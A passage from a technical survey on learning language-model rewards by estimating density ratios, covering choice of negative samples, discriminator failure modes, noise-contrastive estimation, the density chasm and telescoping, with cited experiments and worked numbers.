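Three recent methods for language models work this way but use rewards other than the logit. In RARO (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025, *Escaping the Verifier*), one language model acts as both policy and critic. The critic is shown an expert answer and the policy's answer, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward when its answer is mistaken for the expert's and a partial reward for a tie. VARL (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026, *Right in the Right Way*) multiplies the discriminator's probability D by a check that the answer is correct. RAL, by Bou and colleagues, uses D as the only reward for validly formatted answers. VARL and RAL avoid the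 logit because it is unbounded and can make training unstable. With a perfect discriminator and no correctness check, maximising the average of D minimises a different measure of distance, the Vincze-Le Cam divergence. This divergence is also zero only when policy and expert agree, so the choice between D and the logit matters less when the discriminator is kept up to date with the policy than when the reward is frozen.

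## What the reward measures with base-model and with fine-tuned-model negatives

Base-model and fine-tuned-model negatives lead to rewards that differ by a quantity the developer can compute. For any response y to a given prompt,

log [p_demo(y)/p_base(y)] = log [p_demo(y)/p_SFT(y)] + log [p_SFT(y)/p_base(y)]

The left side is the ideal reward with base negatives. The first term on the right is the ideal reward with SFT negatives, which contains what fine-tuning failed to learn. The second term measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the probability of y, and doesn't involve the expert's distribution. It contains whatever fine-tuning learned: the expert's layout and usual length, the habit of answering a question instead of continuing it, and part of the content.

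The second term will usually be larger than the first. Its average over the expert's responses equals the drop in per-token loss during fine-tuning, summed over the tokens of a response. If the loss on held-out demonstrations falls from 1.5 to 1.2 nats per token and responses are 200 tokens long, the second term averages 60 nats. The first term averages KL(p_demo || p_SFT). The loss alone doesn't determine this value, because part of the remaining 1.2 nats comes from the expert's own unpredictability. In the four-type example, the base reward averages 2.09 nats over the demonstrations, and the second term accounts for 1.97 of them.

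Best-of-N and the early stages of reinforcement learning compare the fine-tuned model's samples with one another, so a term's effect on which responses score best depends on how much it varies among those samples, not on how large it is on average. Nearly all of the samples already have the expert's format, but some have the fine-tuned style more strongly than others. A reward learned with base-model negatives scores those samples higher for it, while one learned with fine-tuned-model negatives does so only if the expert's responses have the style even more strongly than the fine-tuned model's.

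A developer with access to both models' probabilities can also mix the two rewards by training one discriminator on SFT negatives and adding w times the second term to its logit. Setting w to 0 keeps the SFT reward, and 1 gives the base reward. If training starts from the fine-tuned model with β = 1, w = 0 leads to the demonstration distribution and any larger value overshoots it.

### What remains after good fine-tuning

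If fine-tuning reproduced the expert perfectly, the first term would be zero for every response, and a constant reward cannot rank responses. Real fine-tuned models don't match the expert perfectly, but the closer they come, the smaller the true differences in reward between responses, while the error in estimating those differences from a given number of demonstrations stays about the same.

The differences that remain after fine-tuning are those the model could not represent or had too few examples to learn. They include mistakes the expert avoids and marks of authorship unrelated to quality. Suppose 2% of the expert's responses and 5% of the fine-tuned model's contain a factual error, while 90% of the expert's and 30% of the model's show some harmless habit of phrasing. If the two features occur independently, a perfect reward is 0.95 lower for a response with the error and 3.04 lower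 for one without the habit. Best-of-N will then select a mistaken response with the habit over an accurate one without it.

The reward in this example contains no estimation error, since both differences between the authors are real. Matched reinforcement learning at β = 1 would handle both properly, bringing errors down to 2% and the habit up to 90%. Problems arise when someone treats the score as a measure of quality and selects strongly for high scores.

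A large discriminator can also memorise individual demonstrations, and when the real differences between demonstrations and negatives are faint, this is the easiest remaining way to lower the training loss. Its scores then carry little information about new responses. Using the same demonstrations for fine-tuning and for the discriminator makes matters worse. The fine-tuned model has already trained on the expert's answers to those prompts, so its negatives there may contain fewer of the faults that it shows on new prompts. Fine-tuning on one part of the demonstrations and training the discriminator on the rest avoids this, but leaves less data for each. If the loss on held-out, balanced examples stays close to log 2 (0.69), the discriminator has learned almost nothing that generalises.

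### Good responses among the negatives

A fine-tuned model writes many good responses, and the training data label all of them 0. This overlap between the classes is expected and does no harm when estimating a density ratio. The label shows only who wrote a response, and the reward learned with the logistic loss depends on how often the demonstrator writes that kind of response relative to the model. In the four-type example, 60% of the SFT negatives are correct and well formatted, yet such answers get the highest reward of the four types because they make up 80% of the demonstrations. Noise-contrastive estimation requires overlap, since the noise must cover the data.

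A developer should therefore not remove the good answers from the negatives. Filtering changes q, so the reward then suits a policy that starts from the filtered model, while training actually starts from the unfiltered one. If a filter discards half of the correct, well-formatted answers in the SFT negatives, the reward gap between right and wrong answers in good format grows by log 2. A policy trained from the fine-tuned model at β = 1 then ends with 89% correct, well-formatted answers instead of the expert's 80%.

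Overlap causes harm if the developer treats each score as a measure of the response's quality. Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions. The expert gives each half the time, but the fine-tuned model gives the first 80% of the time. With SFT negatives, the first solution gets a reward of log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 and the second gets log(0.5/0.2) = +0.92. These rewards are right for training a policy to vary its solutions as the expert does, but they are wrong as grades, and a rule that discards every response with a negative score would throw out correct work. Base negatives are less prone to this problem because a base model seldom gives a good answer more often than the expert does.

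Memorisation can also make overlap between negatives and demonstrations harmful. Long responses are almost all unique, so a network with enough capacity can lower the score of each negative individually, even if many demonstrations resemble it. Mislabelled negatives are then a real problem, and the remedy is to monitor the held-out loss and stop training early.

### An experiment with GPT-4 demonstrations

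Sun and van der Schaar compared base and SFT negatives directly in an early experiment on small models. They took prompts from Anthropic's dialogues on harmlessness and helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote 25,600 demonstrations for the Harmless task, where the API's content filter blocked many requests, and 42,700 for the Helpful task. They trained GPT-2 on the Harmless task and the two-billion-parameter Gemma on the Helpful task.

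They trained discriminators on three pairings. Two used the demonstrations as positives, one with samples from the base model as negatives and the other with samples from the fine-tuned model. The third used samples from the fine-tuned model as positives and samples from the base model as negatives. They then used each discriminator to select the best of N samples from the fine-tuned model, and scored the selected samples with a public reward model as a stand-in for human judgement.

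Sun and van der Schaar expected the third pairing to work best because of what they call heterogeneity. GPT-4 and GPT-2 are different models, and a discriminator can tell them apart by verb choice or response format without learning anything about harmlessness. Fine-tuning GPT-2 brings it closer to GPT-4 in the qualities that matter, so an even larger share of the remaining differences is incidental. They therefore expected negatives from the fine-tuned model to do worse than negatives from the base model. In the third pairing, the base model and its fine-tuned version share an architecture and pretraining history, which removes most of these cues. The reward also has to rank samples from the fine-tuned model, so telling GPT-4 from GPT-2 is of little use.

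The results for the Harmless task were as follows. For comparison, the fine-tuned model scored 1.79 without selection and the GPT-4 demonstrations scored 1.70.

| Reward used to select | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations against base negatives | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Demonstrations against SFT negatives | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| SFT samples against base negatives | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
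| Human preference labels | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 |

With the demonstrations as positives, increasing N made the selected responses worse. At N = 50, the selected response beat the fine-tuned model's deterministic output on 19% of prompts with base negatives and 17% with SFT negatives, compared with 81% for the third pairing. The third pairing also did best on the Helpful task, though Sun and van der Schaar give that comparison only as a plot.

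They then had GPT-4 judge the third pairing's selections. They gave it each pair of responses in both orders, and a response won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times.

| Third pairing compared with | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, Harmless | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Preference-trained reward, Harmless | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Fine-tuned model, Helpful | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Preference-trained reward, Helpful | 32% | 30% | 38% |

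The reward learned without human labels did better than the preference-trained one on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. These comparisons leave out the two pairings that use demonstrations as positives.

The experiment gives little guidance on whether to use base or SFT negatives. The first two rows of the Harmless table differ by 0.02 to 0.09, mostly within the reported spread. The large effect came from replacing the positives.

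That replacement removed the second model family, but it also brought the two classes much closer together and swapped positives that scored 1.70 for ones that scored about 1.79. Since the demonstrations scored lower than the fine-tuned model's samples, a reward that pointed accurately from the fine-tuned model towards GPT-4 would also have lowered the score, and selecting from 50 samples can move the responses well past the demonstrations. Heterogeneity may still be the main cause, but showing this would require a demonstrator from the same model family.

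The poor result with base negatives is harder to explain by the quality of the demonstrations. According to the split at the start of this section, a perfect version of the reward trained with base negatives is the sum of the other two. The third pairing's reward worked well on its own, so adding it should have helped noticeably, but it barely did. Either the authorship cues varied so much among the samples that they outweighed everything else, or the discriminator learned a few surface features that separated GPT-4 from GPT-2 and never learned the rest of the ratio. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, also warn that training a reward on responses from outdated or mismatched models can degrade it. Base negatives fit that description when the reward has to rank samples from a fine-tuned model.

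Response length is another possible cue. Sun and van der Schaar capped generated responses at the average length of the demonstrations, 48 tokens for Harmless and 128 for Helpful. If the cap also applied to the negatives, many of them would have been recognizable because they stopped mid-sentence.

The third pairing also rewards every GPT-4 mannerism that the small model learned, because samples from the fine-tuned model contain them. It excludes only the mannerisms the small model could not learn. The heterogeneity argument is therefore strongest when the demonstrator is far more capable than the policy, as GPT-4 was here, and weaker when a strong model learns from an expert it can imitate closely.

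### Rewards computed from two models' probabilities

In the third pairing, p_SFT replaces p_demo, so the ideal logit is log p_SFT(y) − log p_base(y), the second term of the split. The developer has both models and can compute this without a classifier. Sun and van der Schaar tried it on the Harmless task and got scores of 2.28 at N = 10 and 2.38 at N = 50, slightly higher than with the discriminator. They report that it needs about three times the memory, because scoring a response requires loading both language models.

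The average of this reward over a policy's responses is KL(π || p_base) − KL(π || p_SFT), so maximising it moves the policy away from the base model while keeping it near the fine-tuned one. With the fine-tuned model as the reference policy and β = 1, the tilting formula gives an optimum proportional to p_SFT²/p_base, which repeats the change that fine-tuning made to the log-probabilities. Among well-formatted answers in the four-type example, the odds of a correct one are 1 to 1 for the base model, 2 to 1 after fine-tuning and 4 to 1 after training on this reward, compared with 8 to 1 for the expert.

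Here the extrapolation helps, because fine-tuning moved the model in the right direction but not far enough. But this reward depends on the demonstrations only through the fine-tuned model, so it can't correct anything that fine-tuning failed to learn. Where fine-tuning made the model worse, for example by teaching it to state guesses confidently, selecting on the ratio makes it even worse. A rising score therefore shows only that the policy has moved further in the direction of fine-tuning.

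*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) builds a token-level reward of this kind. It proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method that infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and concludes that the fine-tuned model's token log-probabilities can serve as a reward. On its own, this reward adds little. The policy that maximises the average of log p_SFT plus its own entropy is p_SFT, so properly regularised training returns the model it started from. Without the entropy term, the reward favours short responses, since every extra token adds a log-probability, which is at most zero.

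Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under an earlier model. They chose a checkpoint halfway through fine-tuning in place of the base model:

r(token) = log p_SFT(token) − log p_half(token)

They fine-tuned four pretrained models of four to eight billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then continued with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. On three instruction-following benchmarks, GPT-4o preferred the resulting models to the fine-tuned ones in 55% to 67% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Without the subtraction, the figure fell to between 40% and 51%, so reinforcement learning mostly made the models worse. Giving the whole reward at the end of the response also did worse than giving it token by token. With the reward at the end, Mistral-7B's figure fell just below 50% on all three benchmarks.

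Li and colleagues got the best results when the subtracted checkpoint had seen about half of the training samples. They explain that an earlier checkpoint inflates the rewards and their variance, while a later one is so close to the final model that little signal is left. The halfway checkpoint has probably learned the format already, so subtracting its log-probability removes much of the formatting reward and keeps the reward for what the model learned later. For the same reason, a half-trained model might be a useful negative generator for a discriminator with demonstrations as positives, although they did not test this.

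One of their examples suggests that the model learns more than style in the later part of fine-tuning, though it is a single hand-made case. They changed a correct solution to an overtime problem so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit while the surrounding tokens kept roughly the same rewards. Their guarantee that gains on this reward carry over to the true one is weak in practice, because it holds only if the gain exceeds twice the response length times the largest error on any token. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.1, the gain must exceed 100 nats.

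### How computed rewards generalise

A reward computed from model probabilities may generalise differently from one computed by a trained scoring head. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types using the same starting models, preference pairs and loss. The explicit type applies a linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response. The implicit type computes β times the log ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model.

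In a controlled test, explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank responses that agree with a statement above ones that disagree. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, far below chance.

The cause is how training on one response affects the scores of others. For an explicit reward, the effect depends on how similar the responses' internal representations are, and those mostly encode meaning. For an implicit reward, it also depends on whether the exact tokens match. Raising the probability of one token lowers that of the alternatives in the same position, including synonyms, so training can raise the score of a preferred response and lower the score of its paraphrase. Razin and colleagues derived this with the internal representations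 held fixed, but their experiments trained the whole network and the results still fit the prediction.

They then trained both types on a general set of chat preferences:

| Accuracy on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | 75% | 65% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 67% | 60% |
| Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |

The implicit rewards did better on unfamiliar subjects, an advantage that Razin and colleagues do not explain. They did rule out the popular explanation for why implicit rewards do worse overall, which is that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers to recognise them. On a graph problem whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, the implicit rewards judged 99% of test pairs correctly, although the underlying model could not produce one valid solution.

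Supervised fine-tuning also raises the probability of the demonstrations' tokens at the expense of alternatives, so log p_SFT − log p_base probably has the same weakness with paraphrases. The Harmless results, where the computed reward did slightly better than the trained discriminator, are compatible with this weakness because the discriminator was only estimating the computed quantity, and every candidate came from the fine-tuned model, whose probabilities describe its own text better than text from other sources. The weakness should matter more when the reward scores responses from another model or from a policy that has moved far from its starting point.

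### When generated and expert text become alike

Self-play fine-tuning has the problem of a shrinking first term by design. In SPIN, the best-known version, the model generates a response to each prompt and is then trained to prefer the demonstration to that response. The updated model generates new responses, and the cycle repeats. The implicit reward is log p_θ(y) − log p_old(y), where p_θ is the model being trained and p_old is the model that generated the negatives. The loss depends only on the difference between the demonstration's reward and the generated response's reward.

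Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPACE* that this breaks down as the model improves. If the generated response is identical to the demonstration, the gap is zero whatever the parameters, so the loss no longer favours any model over another. They replace this loss with the binary loss of noise-contrastive estimation, which scores each response separately. They prove that a model that has reached the demonstration distribution stays there in the next round.

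The argument against the gap-based loss is weaker than it looks, at least for the pairwise logistic loss. Equal expert and model distributions can still produce pairs of different responses. If each gives responses A and B half the time, half of the pairs match and carry no information. In the other half, A is the expert's response as often as B is, so the loss on those pairs is lowest when A and B have equal rewards. The pairwise loss therefore still has the right optimum, apart from the free constant for each prompt.

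That constant matters in self-play. Wang and colleagues found that during SPIN training the rewards of both demonstrations and generated responses fell, and the gap widened only because the generated responses' rewards fell faster. The reward is built from the model's own probability, so the model becomes less likely to write the expert's responses as their rewards fall. With the binary loss, the demonstrations' rewards rose. Over five rounds, Mistral-7B's average on ten benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 52.4 with the binary loss, while SPIN peaked at 49.3 and finished at 48.6.

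The binary loss does not restore the training signal once the model matches the expert. For each response, its expected push on the model's log-probability is proportional to p_demo(y) − p_θ(y), which goes to zero as the two agree. (Wang and colleagues' formula has p_old in place of p_θ, which is right only at the start of a round.) The noise from having a finite set of demonstrations remains.

Their experiments also come close to comparing base and SFT negatives. The first round's negatives come from the untuned Mistral-7B, and those in later rounds come from a model already trained on the demonstrations. With more epochs of training on the first round's negatives, performance levelled off below what a second round with new negatives achieved. Generating three base-model negatives per demonstration raised the first-round average from 50.2 to 51.3 and took 11.3 hours of generation and training.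 Two rounds with one negative per demonstration reached 51.5 in about 8 hours.

This favours SFT negatives for training a model, but it does not directly apply to learning a reward. Wang and colleagues include the negative generator's probability in the classifier, so the target is p_demo in every round. A separate reward model, however, measures something different when the negatives change.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) addresses the same fading signal by adding a second comparison. Its method contrasts demonstrations with the current model's responses, and also contrasts those responses with the initial model's. The two comparisons correspond to the two terms of the split, and the second stays large after the first has shrunk. The method matched or beat supervised fine-tuning with a quarter of the demonstrations. The added comparison should steady training, but like any reward based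 on p_SFT/p_base, it favours whatever the model has already learned, including its mistakes.

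## When the negatives are too far from the demonstrations

If the negatives differ too much from the demonstrations, the discriminator easily separates the two sets, and its logit is no longer a usable estimate of the log density ratio. In the worst case, the true ratio is infinite, and more data would not help.

### Responses the negative generator cannot write

The classifier has a well-defined target only if the negatives cover the demonstrations, as Gutmann and Hyvärinen's theorem requires. Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023) state in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* that the support of the noise (the set of outcomes with non-zero probability) must contain the support of the data. For a reward, this must hold on every prompt, so q(y|x) must be above zero for every response y that the expert might give to x. The negative generator may also write responses that the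 expert never would, and the ideal logit for those is correctly minus infinity.

If a response has p_demo = 0.01 and q = 0, its term in the loss is −0.01 log D, with no second part to penalize a large D. The loss keeps falling as D approaches 1, so the logit rises throughout training. Its final value depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps, which are all unrelated to the expert.

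Language models give almost every token some probability, but developers rarely sample from the full distribution. Top-k sampling draws each token from the k most likely ones, so a single token outside that list gives the whole response a probability of zero. Suppose 2% of the expert's tokens fall outside the generator's list, independently of one another. The probability that a 300-token demonstration contains no such token is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so nearly every demonstration has zero probability under the generator and violates the condition. Nucleus sampling, which cuts the list off at a fixed total probability, causes the same problem.

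A low temperature nearly breaks the condition. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. A token 50 times less likely than the top token becomes 2,500 times less likely at T = 0.5 and about 300 million times less likely at T = 0.2. At T = 0.2, the temperature alone adds roughly 16 nats to the log density ratio for each such token in a demonstration.

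Formatting alone can also separate the negatives from the demonstrations. If every demonstration ends with a line break and no negative does, the two supports do not overlap. The discriminator can then bring its loss to zero using that one character, and training does not push it to learn any other difference. A policy that starts from the negative generator gets about the same very low score for everything it writes, until one sample happens to end in a line break. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to end every sample that way, and the scores are again about the same.

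Cleaning both sets in the same way, including quotation marks, white space, end markers and length limits, removes formatting differences. Sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution avoids truncation, but a weak base model sampled this way often drifts into nonsense. A mixture of truncated and full samples is a reasonable compromise. If a tenth of the negatives come from the full distribution, q is at least a tenth of the full probability everywhere, so no log density ratio exceeds its untruncated value by more than log 10, or 2.30. However, q then no longer exactly matches a reference policy that samples in only one of the two ways.

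### Text that neither source writes

If p_demo and q are both zero for some response, that response contributes nothing to the loss, so D can take any value there. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point for classifiers with any number of classes: training determines the log ratio only where the mixture of all the training distributions has positive density. With finite data the undetermined region is larger, because the examples constrain the network only in their neighbourhood. Elsewhere the logit depends on how the network extrapolates. In one of the paper's illustrations, with two narrow Gaussians centred on −1 and 1, a binary classifier is highly confident across wide regions that contain no data.

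This matters because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, even if they resemble neither the demonstrations nor the negatives. A response that repeats one of the expert's favourite phrases forty times is unlike both, but may still score well. A matched KL penalty gives some protection, because the reference policy then rarely writes text that the negative generator rarely writes. Moving towards such text adds many nats to the policy's KL divergence from the reference.

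Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, study the average of a log density ratio under a third distribution. If the third distribution is the policy π, this average is the policy's expected reward. They consider the favourable case in which the ratio is known exactly and only the average has to be estimated, from N sampled responses. Take any procedure whose interval contains the true average with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the policy. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − 8δ, its interval is at least this wide:

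KL(π || p_demo) + KL(π || q) − 2 log N

If the two divergences add up to 60 nats, a million samples still leave an interval of 32 nats. The theorem assumes only that the divergences are finite, so it also covers policies that produce responses with enormous ratios too rarely for anyone to sample one. The measured average in an ordinary training run will be much steadier than this, but its steadiness doesn't guarantee that it is accurate, even with a perfect reward.

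### Almost perfect classification and a wrong ratio

A milder and much more common problem arises when q is positive everywhere but tiny where the demonstrations are. The classifier then reaches almost perfect accuracy even though its estimate of the density ratio is poor. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) called this the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*.

Rhodes and colleagues' simplest experiment is one-dimensional. The data come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10⁻⁶ and the noise from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, both centred on zero. The true log ratio is b − wx², with b = 13.8 and w = 5 × 10¹¹. They gave the classifier this form and the correct b, leaving only w to learn, and found the lowest loss by grid search, so neither a wrong model nor a bad optimiser could explain an error. With 10,000 samples, the estimate of w was still far off.

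Nearly all the data lie within 5 × 10⁻⁶ of zero, while the closest of 10,000 noise points is typically about 10⁻⁴ away, so any boundary in the gap separates the two sets. The correct w puts the boundary at 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. A w ten times too small puts it at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and will usually still classify every point correctly, but it gives a log ratio of 12.4 at the true boundary, where the correct value is 0.

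A reward with the same fault scores typical demonstrations and typical negatives fairly well but scores the region between them wrongly. Reinforcement learning moves the policy from the negatives toward the demonstrations, so many of its outputs during training fall in that region.

Adding data reduces the error very slowly. When Rhodes and colleagues repeated the experiment at different sample sizes, each equal reduction in error required multiplying the number of samples by the same factor. They note that this agrees with earlier theory, in which the number of samples needed to estimate a KL divergence grows exponentially with the size of the divergence in nats.

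Across their experiments, a single classifier usually worked when KL(p || q) was below about 20 nats and was often badly wrong above that. This threshold is an empirical observation, not a theorem, and a classifier can fail below it, as in the one-dimensional example, where the divergence is only 13.3 nats.

When the negatives are far from the demonstrations, the training loss doesn't show how far. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, show that with one negative per demonstration the lowest possible loss is 2 log 2 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence (in their scaling, the sum of the KL divergences from each distribution to their even mixture). This divergence can't exceed 2 log 2, so the lowest loss will usually be close to zero whether the two distributions are 30 nats apart or 300.

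### How many nats separate two sources of text

The KL divergence between two distributions over responses is a sum over tokens, so small per-token differences add up. An average gap of 0.1 nats per token over 300 tokens gives 30 nats, which is past the threshold.

| Average gap per token | 50 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.1 nats | 5 | 30 | 100 |
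| 0.3 nats | 15 | 90 | 300 |

In the earlier example, fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.3 nats per token, so the base model is at least that far from the expert. For responses of ordinary length, base-model negatives are therefore well beyond 20 nats. Whether fine-tuned-model negatives are too depends on how much the fine-tuned model failed to learn.

Still, 20 nats is only a rough guide for a discriminator that starts from a pretrained language model, because Rhodes and colleagues measured it on Gaussians and small image tasks. A pretrained network already has features for grammar, topic and meaning, and a function built from these may give sensible values between the demonstrations and the negatives, even where there are no examples. If the features are frozen, the discriminator estimates the ratio between two distributions of features, and the KL divergence between those is never larger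 than the one between the full responses. The reward becomes coarser but easier to learn. Best-of-N also needs a less accurate reward than reinforcement learning does, because the reward only has to rank a few similar responses correctly.

There is little evidence on text, and it is mixed. Deng and colleagues corrected their 12-layer model with a single classifier and gained 0.23 nats per token on news articles, or about 9 nats over a 40-token continuation, so one classifier can recover a gap of that size in text. Sun and van der Schaar's reward, trained with base-model negatives, selected poor responses. A density chasm could explain this, but so could the authorship cues that they blame.

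### Slow optimisation and noisy estimates

Rhodes and colleagues used grid search, which removed optimisation from the problem but kept the sampling error. In *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) instead removed the sampling error by assuming unlimited data, and asked how long an optimiser takes to find the minimum.

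In their setting, data and noise are one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 whose means are a large distance R apart. The model has two parameters, one for the mean and one for the normalising constant, and training starts at the noise distribution, where the loss is log 2. At the optimum the loss is about e^(−R²/8), and the surface around it is so flat that parameters off by δ raise the loss by only about R e^(−R²/8) δ². Liu and colleagues proved that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes needs exponentially many steps to get within a constant distance of the true parameters. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature, is also slow because its conventional safe step size is exponentially small here.

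For these Gaussians the KL divergence is R²/2, so the factor e^(R²/8) equals e^(KL/4), which is about 1,800 at 30 nats and about 70 billion at 100 nats. Slow optimisation is a nuisance for short responses, but it could determine whether training works at all for long ones.

The first remedy is normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length at every step. It works because the gradient and curvature shrink by the same exponential factor. In the Gaussian example, the number of steps then grows only as R⁶/δ². The general proof assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters and that its curvature at the optimum does not differ too much between directions. It also assumes an exponential family (a model whose log density is linear in its parameters, apart from the normaliser) with bounded parameters and well-behaved Fisher information.

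They could not guarantee the last condition for the logistic loss when the distributions are far apart, so they also changed the loss. For a logit s, the exponential loss is e^(−s/2) on data and e^(s/2) on noise. Setting the derivative of p e^(−s/2) + q e^(s/2) to zero gives s = log(p/q), the same optimum as for the logistic loss. With this loss and normalised steps, the number of steps needed is polynomial in the distance between the parameters.

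Liu and colleagues tested both changes on Gaussians and on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Normalised steps clearly beat ordinary ones, and on Gaussians the exponential loss improved the results further. On MNIST they could compare only the loss reached, because the true ratio is unknown. A linear layer on top of a frozen language model comes fairly close to meeting their assumptions, but a fully trained network does not. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, already divides each step by a running measure of gradient size, so developers probably already get much of the benefit.

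The exponential loss looks risky for text. Liu and colleagues themselves found that it can be numerically unstable when the distributions are well separated. A single odd demonstration with a logit of −30 contributes e¹⁵, or 3.3 million, to the loss, compared with 30 under the logistic loss.

A better optimiser also doesn't reduce sampling error. It reaches the minimum of the finite-sample loss sooner, but Lee and colleagues proved that this minimum can be very far from the true parameters. Their data have d independent coordinates, each with density proportional to exp(−x⁴/σ⁴), where σ makes the variance 1. Independence and a single peak make this an easy distribution by most standards. The noise is a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, a common choice in practice. The model is an exponential family that contains the true distribution, and there is one noise point per data point.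 As the sample size n goes to infinity, the mean squared error of the estimated parameters is at least e^(cd)/n for some constant c > 0, so it grows at least exponentially with the dimension.

Small mismatches between the two densities multiply across coordinates. Their overlap, measured by the integral of √(pq), is about 0.991 in one coordinate, 0.40 over 100 coordinates, and 0.0001 over 1,000. In simulations with 500 samples from each distribution and between 70 and 120 dimensions, the error grew roughly exponentially with the dimension.

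The theorem concerns one constructed distribution, so it does not show that every choice of noise fails this way. The lesson for text is that matching summary statistics is not enough, because negatives with the expert's average length and word frequencies could still be very far from the demonstrations as whole responses. Choosing the noise that minimises the variance is a separate question.

### Dividing the ratio into steps

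The simplest remedy is a better negative generator. Gutmann and colleagues recommend fitting a preliminary model to the data and using its samples as the noise, then repeating this with the improved model. In a simulation by Gutmann and Hyvärinen, repeating the procedure gave more accurate estimates than keeping the noise fixed. Using samples from a fine-tuned model as negatives is the first round of this procedure. However, when the reward is the ratio itself, changing the generator changes what the reward means.

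Telescoping keeps the original ratio. Rhodes and colleagues place intermediate distributions, which they call waymarks, between p and q and write

log(p/q) = log(p/p₁) + log(p₁/p₂) + … + log(p_(m−1)/q)

Telescoping trains a classifier for each pair of neighbouring distributions and adds up the logits. Neighbouring distributions are hard to tell apart, so each classifier has to get its ratio roughly right to do well. In the one-dimensional experiment, telescoping with 100 samples beat a single classifier with 100,000. With Gaussians in 320 dimensions, it accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats.

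Their MNIST experiment also shows when telescoping is unnecessary. They fitted three noise distributions of increasing quality to the images, then learned a density model with each. The results are in bits per dimension, where lower is better.

| Noise distribution | Noise alone | Single classifier | Telescoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
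| Neural spline flow | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

With Gaussian noise, the single classifier learned almost nothing, and telescoping helped a great deal. With the copula as noise, the single classifier produced a model worse than the noise itself. With the neural network as noise, the two methods performed almost equally well.

Waymarks are harder to make for text than for images. For images, Rhodes and colleagues take weighted sums of a data point and a noise point, but two sentences can't be averaged token by token. For discrete data, they take some positions from one example and the rest from the other. Combining a demonstration and a negative this way would usually produce an abrupt shift mid-sentence, and a classifier could detect that shift and ignore the rest of the text.

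The fine-tuned model is a more natural waymark between the base model and the expert because it writes coherent text and already exists. The ratio then splits into the two terms described earlier. If fine-tuning accounts for 90 nats of the gap, the developer can compute those 90 nats and needs to learn only log(p_demo/p_SFT). The split is useful when reinforcement learning starts from the base model. If it starts from the fine-tuned model, the matched reward is log(p_demo/p_SFT) alone.

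*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) notes that only the product of all the ratios in any such chain gives the desired ratio, so each intermediate ratio adds its own error.

### Which intermediate distributions help

When even the fine-tuned model is too far from the expert, the developer needs intermediate distributions (waymarks). *Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants* (Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski, 2023) gives the clearest theory of where to put them. It compares the geometric path, which averages log densities, with the arithmetic path, which averages the densities.

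With no intermediate distributions, the squared error of noise-contrastive estimation grows at least exponentially with the squared distance between the parameters. The geometric path reduces this growth to polynomial. For one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 that are 30 nats apart, the error bounds are at least about 7,200/N without a path and at most 60/N with the geometric path, where N is the total number of samples. With the plain arithmetic path, the error still grows exponentially. A reweighted arithmetic path does better than the geometric path, but it requires knowing the normalising constant in advance, so the proposed method estimates that constant first.

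These theorems assume exponential families whose log normaliser is strongly convex (and, for the polynomial bound, also smooth). They also assume perfect samples from every intermediate distribution, and the results on paths assume infinitely many small steps. The theorems are about estimating one number, the normalising constant of a density whose formula is otherwise known, whereas a reward designer has no formula for p_demo and has to learn a whole function.

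That difference matters for the most obvious waymark, a pool of half demonstrations and half negatives. Consider a demonstration that is 30 nats likelier under the expert than under q. Its probability under the pool is half its probability under the expert, so the step from the expert to the pool covers only 0.69 nats, and the step from the pool to q covers the other 29.3. To split the 30 nats evenly, the pool would need one demonstration per 3.3 million negatives. Pooling therefore does little to help a classifier learn the ratio.

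The geometric path has a convenient counterpart in reinforcement learning. A point on it has density proportional to q^(1−t) p_demo^t, which is exactly the optimal policy for a matched reward with penalty coefficient β = 1/t. Half-trained policies are thus natural waymarks. A developer can train with β = 2, stop, draw new negatives from the resulting policy π₁ and train a new discriminator on them. The identity

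log(p_demo/π_ref) = log(p_demo/π₁) + log(π₁/π_ref)

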